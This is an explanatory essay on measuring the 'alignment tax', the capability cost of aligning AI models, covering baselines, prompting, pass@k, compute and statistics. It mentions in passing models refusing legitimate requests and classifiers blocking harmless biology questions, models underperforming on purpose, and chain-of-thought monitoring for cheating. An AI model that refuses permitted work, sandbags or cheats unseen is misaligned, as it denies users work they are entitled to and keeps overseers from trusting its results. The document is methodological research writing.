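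Wang and colleagues show how easily a small sample can mislead. They found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

Equally knowledgeable models can differ greatly in safety. Among three with similar capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok-4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. A customer who doesn't care about safety may therefore find a less aligned rival without giving up much capability, at least as these two tests measure it. But which rival counts as less aligned depends on the safety test. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, but was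 the worst at recognizing harmless records of an AI's actions as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can look well aligned because it is incompetent.

Comparing two generations from the same company removes some of the differences, but not enough. Amin studied base models and uses "alignment tax" for a trade-off between reasoning and truthfulness, rather than the usual meaning of a loss from alignment work. One measure, coupling, is high when a model's internal activity is similar on reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts. It was 0.025 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. Amin credits better selection of training data with eliminating the tax, but concedes that other parts of training also changed and that this was not "a controlled ablation", an experiment that changes one component at a time.

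The concession is more damaging than Amin allows. The older Qwen2.5 already had a coupling of 0.830 at 3 billion parameters, so the largest improvement depends on one small model that may have been unusual. To credit data selection, someone would have to train two Qwen models that differed only in their data. A comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is even less likely to isolate a cause than this one between two generations from the same developer.

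### Why the tax needs a date

Unlike a matched run, the best available rival changes every few weeks. Anthropic dated its document on Fable 5.1 September 1, 2026, and Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's capability index of 162 for Sol, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra. When Astra came out and replaced Sol as the baseline, Fable's tax on this index therefore went from −2 to 2, although Fable had not changed.

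For a product that stays the same, the tax against the best rival at time *t* is

T(t) = max S(b) − S(a),

where the maximum covers every rival *b* on sale at that time. Unless a rival leaves the market, this number can only stay level or rise. It falls when the company releases something better, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2 in November. The lag of open models moves in the same way. Kimi's grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its release simply because time passed, and it will shrink when a better open model appears.

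The best rival also depends on the type of work. On Epoch AI's software engineering tests, Fable 5.1 still led Astra by 167 to 164, so its tax for programmers was −3 while its overall tax was 2. The newest models show a similar split. Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index in early December, but in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They also judged GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering and called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive".

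Sometimes neither product is good enough for a small difference in scores to matter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. For jobs like those, the alternative to an aligned assistant may still be a person.

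## Making the two systems comparable

A test score depends on how testers use a model as well as on the model itself. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3, for example, shrank when testers added a few examples to GPT-3's prompt. Anyone who has chosen a baseline therefore still has to choose its elicitation, which means the prompts, examples, samples, tools or fine-tuning that get a model to show what it can do. If *e* stands for those choices, the tax is

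T = S(b, e_b) − S(a, e_a).

Using identical settings for both systems favors a system that was trained with those settings. A tester can instead search for the best settings for each system, spending the same effort on both and using practice questions that don't appear in the test. This is the better method for learning what training did to a network, because the tester should then get the best performance possible from both models. To predict whether customers will leave, the tester should use each product as customers do, and few customers would write a thousand-token prompt to get useful answers from a base model.

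### Prompt format

Testers commonly give a model a multiple-choice exam either by listing the options and asking for a letter, or by showing only the question and checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. The second method is called a cloze test.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. On cloze versions of HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions), which don't list the answer options, the newer models did no better than older ones with the same pretraining compute. With the options listed, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, switching from listed options to cloze cut their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions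 and didn't necessarily know more.

An assistant has usually been trained on this format too. If the base model hasn't, the assistant's score will include the benefit of that training, and the measured tax will be too low.

### Worked examples in the prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a prompt alone could turn a base model into an assistant. The prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models scored answers to 1,000 requests on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, using a scale of 1 to 5. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 averaged 4.47. Its alignment tax against its own base model depended on the base model's prompt.

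| Prompt for the base model | Base model's average | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| A simple template with no examples | 2.90 | −1.57 |
| Plain examples | 3.18 | −1.29 |
| Examples retrieved to resemble each question | 3.72 | −0.75 |
| URIAL | 4.33 | −0.14 |

For the model with 70 billion parameters, the tax went from −1.34 with the template to +0.07 with URIAL.

Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They gave the base model the beginning of the chat model's answer and checked which token it would write next. The two models agreed on the most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three. The larger disagreements were mostly over stylistic words and safety disclaimers, which suggests that most of the chat model's knowledge came from pretraining.

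A good prompt for the base model can also reveal a loss from alignment that a weak prompt would miss. With the URIAL prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the official instruction-tuned version answered that it had not.

However, URIAL aligns the baseline as well as eliciting its abilities. One of its three example responses gives sympathy and ethical advice to a user who asks about torturing a thieving friend, and the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29. Removing that example may not be enough, because the larger model's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 with only the general description and a single example about renewable energy. A tester who wants an unaligned baseline should delete both the ethical example and the instructions about harmlessness, then check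 that the model still complies with harmful requests.

These results are from 2023 and mostly measure conversation quality. Lin and colleagues cautioned that programming, mathematics and agent tasks might still need training. A few well-styled examples would probably do little to close a gap like the one between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model in mathematics. Later researchers have tried stronger methods on such gaps, including repeated sampling and brief fine-tuning.

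### More than one attempt

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. If every attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a tuned model solves 60% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while its base model solves each problem on 10% of attempts.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Tuned model | Tax |
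|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 60 | −50.0 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 60 | −25.6 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 60 | −3.0 |
| 9 | 61.3 | 60 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 87.8 | 60 | 27.8 |

The base model is ahead from the ninth attempt on, because further attempts never help the tuned model. This can't be predicted from the single-attempt score, since a base model that always solved the same tenth of the problems and never the others would also score 10% on the first attempt, but would not improve with more attempts.

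Testers usually estimate pass@k by making *n* attempts, where *n* is larger than *k*, and counting the number *c* that succeed. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

Pass@k measures whether a model can solve a problem within k attempts, which may overstate what a user gets. Someone with nine different answers and no way to check them doesn't have a solution. Pass@k is closer to practical value in programming, where tests can identify the working attempt.

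### Do reasoning models lose abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found the same crossover in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

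Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The trained model's less random sampling explained only part of this narrowing. When they raised its randomness to match the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

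RLVR trains capability, not safety, but the sign of any tax against a base model could depend on *k* in the same way. The settings favored the trained models, since both systems received the prompt from RLVR training and the base models had no worked examples, which makes the base models' eventual lead more impressive. In the programming experiments, though, the starting models were already assistants or had learned from a reasoning model, so those results don't describe raw base models.

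The main objection is that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. Answers on the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The crossover also appeared on programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, although six AIME problems are too few to show how much it contributes on that test.

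In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every *k* they tested, up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends partly on how well that model spots flawed arguments, though the researchers confirmed its reliability with manual checks.

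They also proved that RLVR should make correct reasoning more common even though it rewards only the answer, not the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, it earns an above-average reward, and training reinforces it. But the proof requires each group of sampled answers to include both successes and failures. It doesn't show that a model can learn to solve a problem it fails on every attempt, so it is consistent with much of what Yue and colleagues claim.

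Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, proposed counting a problem as solved only if the model succeeds on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the invented example, the base model solves every problem when τ is 5% and none when τ is 20%, while the tuned model solves 60% either way. The tax is +40 points at the first threshold and −60 at the second, so the choice of threshold determines which model looks better. Someone searching for a proof may accept one success in a thousand attempts if a computer can check them, but a customer asking for tax advice would not.

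*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves, because training can commit the model to wrong approaches instead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues that a suitable training curriculum can take a model past its base. Wen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the trained model kept a higher pass@k than its base up to 1,024 attempts. The narrowing seems real in many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, but it is probably not inevitable with reinforcement learning.

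### Asking the aligned model for variety

Extra samples help only if they differ, as *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes for mathematical proofs. Liu's study of homogenized answers found that aligned models often repeat themselves. An aligned model may therefore gain less than its base model from the same number of samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the repetition partly to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text.

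Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 method, is meant to recover the variety with a prompt. Instead of repeatedly asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and a probability for each, then picks among them using those probabilities. The model has to produce several different answers in one response, and its weights don't change.

The probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a prompt that only asks for many answers. When the models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 77.6% on coverage with Verbalized Sampling and 92.8% with the simpler prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.3% and 92.4%. Adding probabilities to the simpler prompt raised Llama's score slightly but lowered GPT-4o's.

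Either kind of prompt could change a measured tax. Suppose that asking for varied approaches gives the tuned model in the earlier example a 5% chance per attempt on each problem it used to fail. Its pass@9 rises from 60% to about 75%, and the base model doesn't overtake it until the 17th attempt. A tester who optimizes the base model's prompt but samples the tuned model in the ordinary way would miss this gain and overstate the loss. Prompting may not recover all the lost variety, however. *PRISM* (2026) notes that the loss can come from post-training data and the model's learned weights as well as from the sampling method.

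### Reasoning budget and tools

Reasoning models can write anything from a few lines to many pages before answering, and more reasoning usually raises the score, as it did for Fable 5.1 on CursorBench. Both systems therefore need comparable reasoning budgets.

Giving both systems the same token limit, as Yue and colleagues did at 16,384, only partly solves the problem. If safety training has taught a model to stop after one page and its baseline writes three, both may still be under the limit. The tester can run both at several effort levels and compare their scores at equal average lengths. If the gap in scores disappears, the aligned model reasons less but not necessarily worse, and a user may be able to correct that by raising the effort level.

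Giving both systems the same tools can also widen the gap between them, because a base model that has never learned the format for running code or searching the web will get little from either. This is less of a problem for a matched run or a helpful-only model, which has usually learned the same format as the aligned model. For a base model, a tester can report results with and without tools, or train the model on the format first.

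### Giving every model the same practice

Even with prompts and extra samples, one system may still be less familiar with the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all 56 base models on the same data before testing them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

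Before this fine-tuning, the newer models led older ones with equal pretraining compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterward, both gaps were about half a point and no longer statistically significant. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16. Pythia models had scored no better than chance and Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly superior, but after the same fine-tuning the two families improved similarly with compute.

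The researchers tested the method on a gap they had created themselves. They fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger old models, which gave the copies a lead over the originals of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training the copies and the originals further on the same data cut each lead to 0.6 points. The method also worked on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, where the newer models' lead fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

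The practice worked less well when it didn't resemble the test. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the gap fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, perhaps because most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

The choice of data can matter even more for reasoning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They proposed a method that needs only one example with a known answer. They first train the model on that example with reinforcement learning, then on the test questions, treating its most common answer to each question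 as correct.

The model is trained on the test questions but not on their answers. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it for reasoning. The fine-tuned models' lead, originally 27 points on average, almost vanished. The exceptions were models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which kept their advantage, as Yue and colleagues had also found using pass@k. The agreement between two quite different methods is good evidence that the base models already had much of the measured ability, at least in the Qwen2.5 family, which both studies mostly used.

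This kind of practice can teach new skills as well as reveal old ones, especially when it includes hundreds of thousands of examples. If alignment damaged a skill and the practice repairs it, the measured alignment tax will be close to zero even though users of the released assistant are still affected by the loss. Practice can also weaken the aligned model's refusals, so the tester should measure both systems' refusals before and after, and report the original scores alongside the adjusted ones.

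### Turning lost points into extra computing

An aligned model can recover some of its lost performance with more compute. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposes measuring the tax by how much more it needs. If an aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the baseline's performance, its tax is T%. A company can then estimate the tax in money, which is harder with a 3-point drop on an exam.

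His first example is a model that always needs best-of-2, which means writing two answers and keeping the better one. It uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. In his second example, the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and he gives the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. As a commenter noted, this is a mistake. The other 90% of tasks still cost 1 unit each, so the average cost is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3,

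which is 30% more than before. In general, using best-of-*n* on a fraction *f* of tasks adds f × (n − 1). The published formula counts the first of the four answers as an extra cost, although the model would have written it anyway.

Even the 30% figure leaves out the compute needed to choose the best answer. If a reward model scores all four answers and each score takes a tenth as much compute as writing an answer, the total rises to 34%. The system also has to identify which 10% of tasks need the extra attempts. If it can't, it must use best-of-4 on every task, and the tax is at least 300%.

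The conversion fails when more computing doesn't restore the performance. In the pass@k example, the base model can match the tuned model's 60% with nine attempts, but the tuned model can't exceed 60% however many attempts it gets, so its tax at a target of 80% has no finite value. The same is true of a task that the aligned model always refuses or a classifier always blocks, because more attempts never produce an answer, however testers score the refusal. If the model instead refuses at random on 40% of attempts, a user needs 1.67 attempts on average to get an answer. More samples may also fail to help if a model underperforms on purpose.

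A tester should report the percentage of tasks that extra computing can't recover separately from how much extra computing the others need. An average over the recoverable tasks alone could make a model that refuses a tenth of legitimate requests appear to have almost no alignment tax.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a different safety property. A model is monitorable if an observer, usually another model, can predict important facts about its behavior, such as whether it cheated on a task. Observers predicted these facts much better when they read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, than when they read only its actions and answers.

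OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It tested each model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a large model at low effort, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. But it used more compute, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

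Elsewhere on the same page, the term means a small loss of capability. The two meanings are compatible, but one compares the models at equal capability and the other at equal computing. In an invented example, the large model scores 70 at low effort using 100 units of computing, and the small model needs 130 units to match it. At equal capability, the tax is 30% more computing. If the large model could score 72 with 130 units, the tax at equal computing is 2 points. A reader who sees a number labelled only "the monitorability tax" can't tell which comparison produced it.

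Both versions use the larger model as the baseline, but it is no less aligned in the usual sense than the smaller one, since OpenAI trained the two models in the same way. The tax is the cost of choosing a model that is easier to oversee. It leaves out waiting time, which could matter a great deal. A model can generate several samples at once, but it has to write a long chain of thought one token at a time, so a customer may notice the delay before the cost.

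OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar work. Other developers can now repeat part of the analysis on their own models, because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test datasets and the code for calculating the monitorability score.

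## Calculating and reporting the tax

A developer often has several possible baselines, and comparing a product with all of them helps show where its losses come from. In an example with invented figures, a company sells an assistant with classifiers around it. The company has run one suite of 930 questions on its own models and a competitor's product, and has estimated how a capability-only system would have done. The finished product scores 66.

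| Baseline | Baseline's score | Product's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48 | −18 |
| Helpful-only model | 72 | 6 |
| Aligned model with safeguards off | 70 | 4 |
| Competitor's product | 68 | 2 |
| Capability-only system (estimated) | 75 to 80 | 9 to 14 |

### Adding up the steps

The first three baselines are versions of the company's own model, so the tax against the base model splits into steps:

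48 − 66 = (48 − 72) + (72 − 70) + (70 − 66) = −24 + 2 + 4 = −18.

Training the model to be useful added 24 points, alignment training took away 2, and the safeguards took away 4. The company could truthfully announce that its product beats the base model by 18 points, but someone who saw only that number wouldn't learn of either loss. The capability-only system would have scored 3 to 8 points more than the helpful-only model. Adding the 6 points lost to alignment training and the safeguards gives the tax of 9 to 14 points.

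Unlike the marginal taxes from leaving out one step at a time, these steps always add up to the total tax, because each one starts where the last one ended. But the size of each step depends on the order. If the helpful-only model would score 67 with the safeguards on, counting the safeguards first assigns 5 points of the tax to them and 1 to alignment training. The order matters because the classifiers and the training block some of the same questions, and the loss on those questions is counted under whichever comes first.

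### Which of these taxes could be noise?

Suppose each measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is about right for 930 questions with one answer each. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference is

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points,

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.2 points either way. The competitor's lead of 2 points could therefore be anything from a 2-point deficit to a 6-point lead. The same is true of the 2 points lost in alignment training.

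The company can do better without asking any more questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis, which subtracts the two systems' scores question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and pairing removes that shared variation. If ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores on individual questions, the standard error becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂).

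With ρ at 0.5, this is 1.5 points. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and similarly found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score.

| Baseline | Tax | 95% interval, unpaired | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −18 | −22.2 to −13.8 | −20.9 to −15.1 |
| Helpful-only model | 6 | 1.8 to 10.2 | 3.1 to 8.9 |
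| Aligned model with safeguards off | 4 | −0.2 to 8.2 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| Competitor's product | 2 | −2.2 to 6.2 | −0.9 to 4.9 |

Pairing is enough to distinguish the safeguards' tax from zero, but not the competitor's lead.

For safeguards, the company only needs to run the model once, because the weights are the same with the classifiers on and off. It can store the answers and count as failures the ones that the classifiers would have blocked. If they block 46 of the 930 questions and the model had answered 37 of those 46 correctly, the tax is 37/930, or 4.0 points, with a standard error of only about 0.6. If the product sends blocked requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them, the company also has to score the fallback model's answers.

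Measuring a 2-point tax reliably takes a large test. With Miller's illustrative variances, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 8,700 questions with one answer each, or 2,800 with ten. Repeating questions helps because part of the noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages repeated answers.

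The real uncertainty can be larger than the formula gives, for example when questions come in groups. If several questions are about one passage, a model that misreads the passage will miss them all. When Miller allowed for this on the reading test DROP, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the company's standard errors are too small by that much, even the 6-point tax against the helpful-only model is no longer clearly above zero in the unpaired test. A simple check, which that paper also uses, is to test a model against itself. If two runs of the same assistant differ by 3 points, a 3-point tax against another model is weak evidence of a real tax.

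Using more baselines also raises the chance of a false alarm. If four taxes are all truly zero and each is tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 19%, assuming the tests are independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that comparing several models on one test requires both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by four, giving a threshold of 1.25%. The paired tax for the safeguards still narrowly meets this threshold.

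The right interval also depends on what the company wants to claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because the benchmark might have contained different questions. Accuracy on the wider population is usually what matters for an alignment tax, since customers will bring their own questions.

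### Showing that there is no tax

A small enough test would miss almost any loss, so a statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that alignment caused no loss. To claim that a tax is negligible, a developer can use an equivalence test. The developer chooses a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero.

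*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used this method with a 5-point margin. The extraction task passed, with a tax of 0.55 points. The JSON task had a tax of 3.52 points and failed because one of the two required intervals ran from about 2.0 to 5.3, past the margin. In the invented example, the paired 90% interval for alignment training runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points. The company could call that equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not 3, so it has to choose the margin before seeing the results.

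### Putting bounds on a baseline nobody built

The capability-only score of 75 to 80 has to be estimated, since there is no system to test. One way is to start from the best relevant system that exists and add the gain that the freed resources might have produced. Here the starting point is the helpful-only model's score of 72. Suppose the alignment budget would have increased the resources for capability by 19%, a quarter of a doubling, and that alignment also took three months. The company is unsure how quickly methods improve and how much each doubling of effective resources raises the score.

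| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 72 | 72 |
| Doublings from the freed budget | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doublings from three months of better methods | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Points per doubling | 4 | 8 |
| Capability-only score | 75 | 80 |
| Product's tax | 9 | 14 |

Publishing only the midpoint, 11.5, would make the estimate look more precise than it is. It would also hide which assumption affects the estimate most. Changing the points per doubling from 4 to 8 moves the estimate by 3 or 4 points, while changing the rate at which methods improve moves it by only 1 or 2. A critic who thinks the company is wrong about either assumption can recalculate with another number. The company could narrow the range by checking how much its earlier models gained from extra resources.

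The range of 9 to 14 leaves out the noise in the two measured scores, so it isn't a confidence interval. Including that noise would widen it to roughly 5 to 18 without pairing. The range also doesn't cover the possibility that a company free to ignore alignment would have chosen a quite different design.

Suppose the company had never built the helpful-only model, and its aligned model refused 3% of the questions. The model could have answered anywhere from none to all of those questions correctly, so refusing them lowered its score by 0 to 3 points. If it would have done as well on them as on the rest, the loss is about 2.2 points. The range of 0 to 3 requires no assumption about how hard the refused questions were, but it excludes side effects on the questions the model did answer, which require a matched run to measure.

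*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. When a developer tests a different version of a model from the one it releases, the standard similarly asks for an estimate of the difference in capability between the two. It acknowledges that no established method exists, and accepts a comparison on another benchmark or a description of how the training differed and what effect that might have had.

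### A short form for reporting a tax

No standard covers alignment taxes, but guidance on model testing supplies most of what a report needs. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation, the number of refusals where they matter, the uncertainty, and the results under other test conditions. Miller suggests a table that names the model and its baseline and gives the difference between their scores, the standard error of that difference, a confidence interval, and the correlation between the scores. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide that covers test design and reporting. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, built on that draft in its *Best Practice* (2026).

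NAAIMES adds that testers should always score both systems' outputs the same way, even if they prompt each system differently to get its best performance.

The form below is filled in for the example's tax against the helpful-only model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much do refusal training and safeguards together lower the score? |
| Aligned system | Released version, all classifiers on, no fallback |
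| Baseline and how it was made | Helpful-only model from the same checkpoint, with neutral data in place of refusal examples |
| Elicitation | Same tools and token limit; five prompts tried for each system on separate questions |
| Refusals | Product: 3% refused by the model and 5% blocked by classifiers, all scored as failures. Baseline: none |
| Tasks and weights | 930 questions, equally weighted; 10% are about biology |
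| Result | Tax of 6 points overall: 2 on general questions and 42 on biology |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.9, paired, one answer per question |
| Date | Date of the test, and of each system's release |

The result has to include the tax for each subject separately. The classifiers in this example block only biology questions, so the overall tax of 6 points is too low for biology and too high for the other subjects.

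### Signs of a badly chosen baseline

The first thing to check in someone else's figure is whether the scoring method suits only one of the two systems. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Some widely used scoring programs look for the final answer inside a box, a formatting command common in mathematical writing. The trained models used the box more often than the base models, which tended to state their answers in a sentence. On 500 school science questions, a program that read only the box gave one trained model a lead of 30.6 points. Scoring the same answers with a program that accepted either form cut the lead to 9.8 points.

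Across four pairs of models with seven billion parameters, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the answer format. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered that share only to 79%. But Lyu found almost no such effect in a larger pair trained with another recipe. These models were trained for capability, but an alignment tax measured against a base model can go wrong in the same way.

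Other scoring errors can be just as large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option a model mentioned as its answer. Models that gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong were marked wrong, which created a false lead of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a strict scorer rejected "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", so accuracy on the extraction task appeared to fall to 62% partway through training when it was really 99%. Reading twenty of the answers marked wrong would probably have exposed any of these problems.

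A low tax may also mean that the test never triggered the model's safety behavior. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that ordinary harmless tasks rarely do. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, and had another model judge whether the aligned assistant or a version with its refusals suppressed gave the more helpful answer. The aligned models generally lost more often in the five other languages tested than in English, so an English-only test could understate the tax for many users. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the loss; the aligned models answered, but with less practical detail.

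Qwen3, one of the four models, seemed to have a low tax in some languages only because its safety training hardly worked in them. A report should therefore give the safety gain alongside the tax.

Some other signs are quicker to check:

- The "base" model is already an assistant, which its full name often reveals.
- The baseline scores well below what its own developer published. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning, which found that they had significantly understated the scores of the original models. An error like this makes a tax look too small.
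- A helpful-only model scores below the aligned one on harmless subjects, which may mean that removing its refusals damaged it.
- The rival's score is months old, or the report gives no date.
- The report gives only an average, which can hide heavy refusals or losses in one subject. The three tasks in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* had an average tax of 11.4 points, but the routing task alone had a tax of 30.2.
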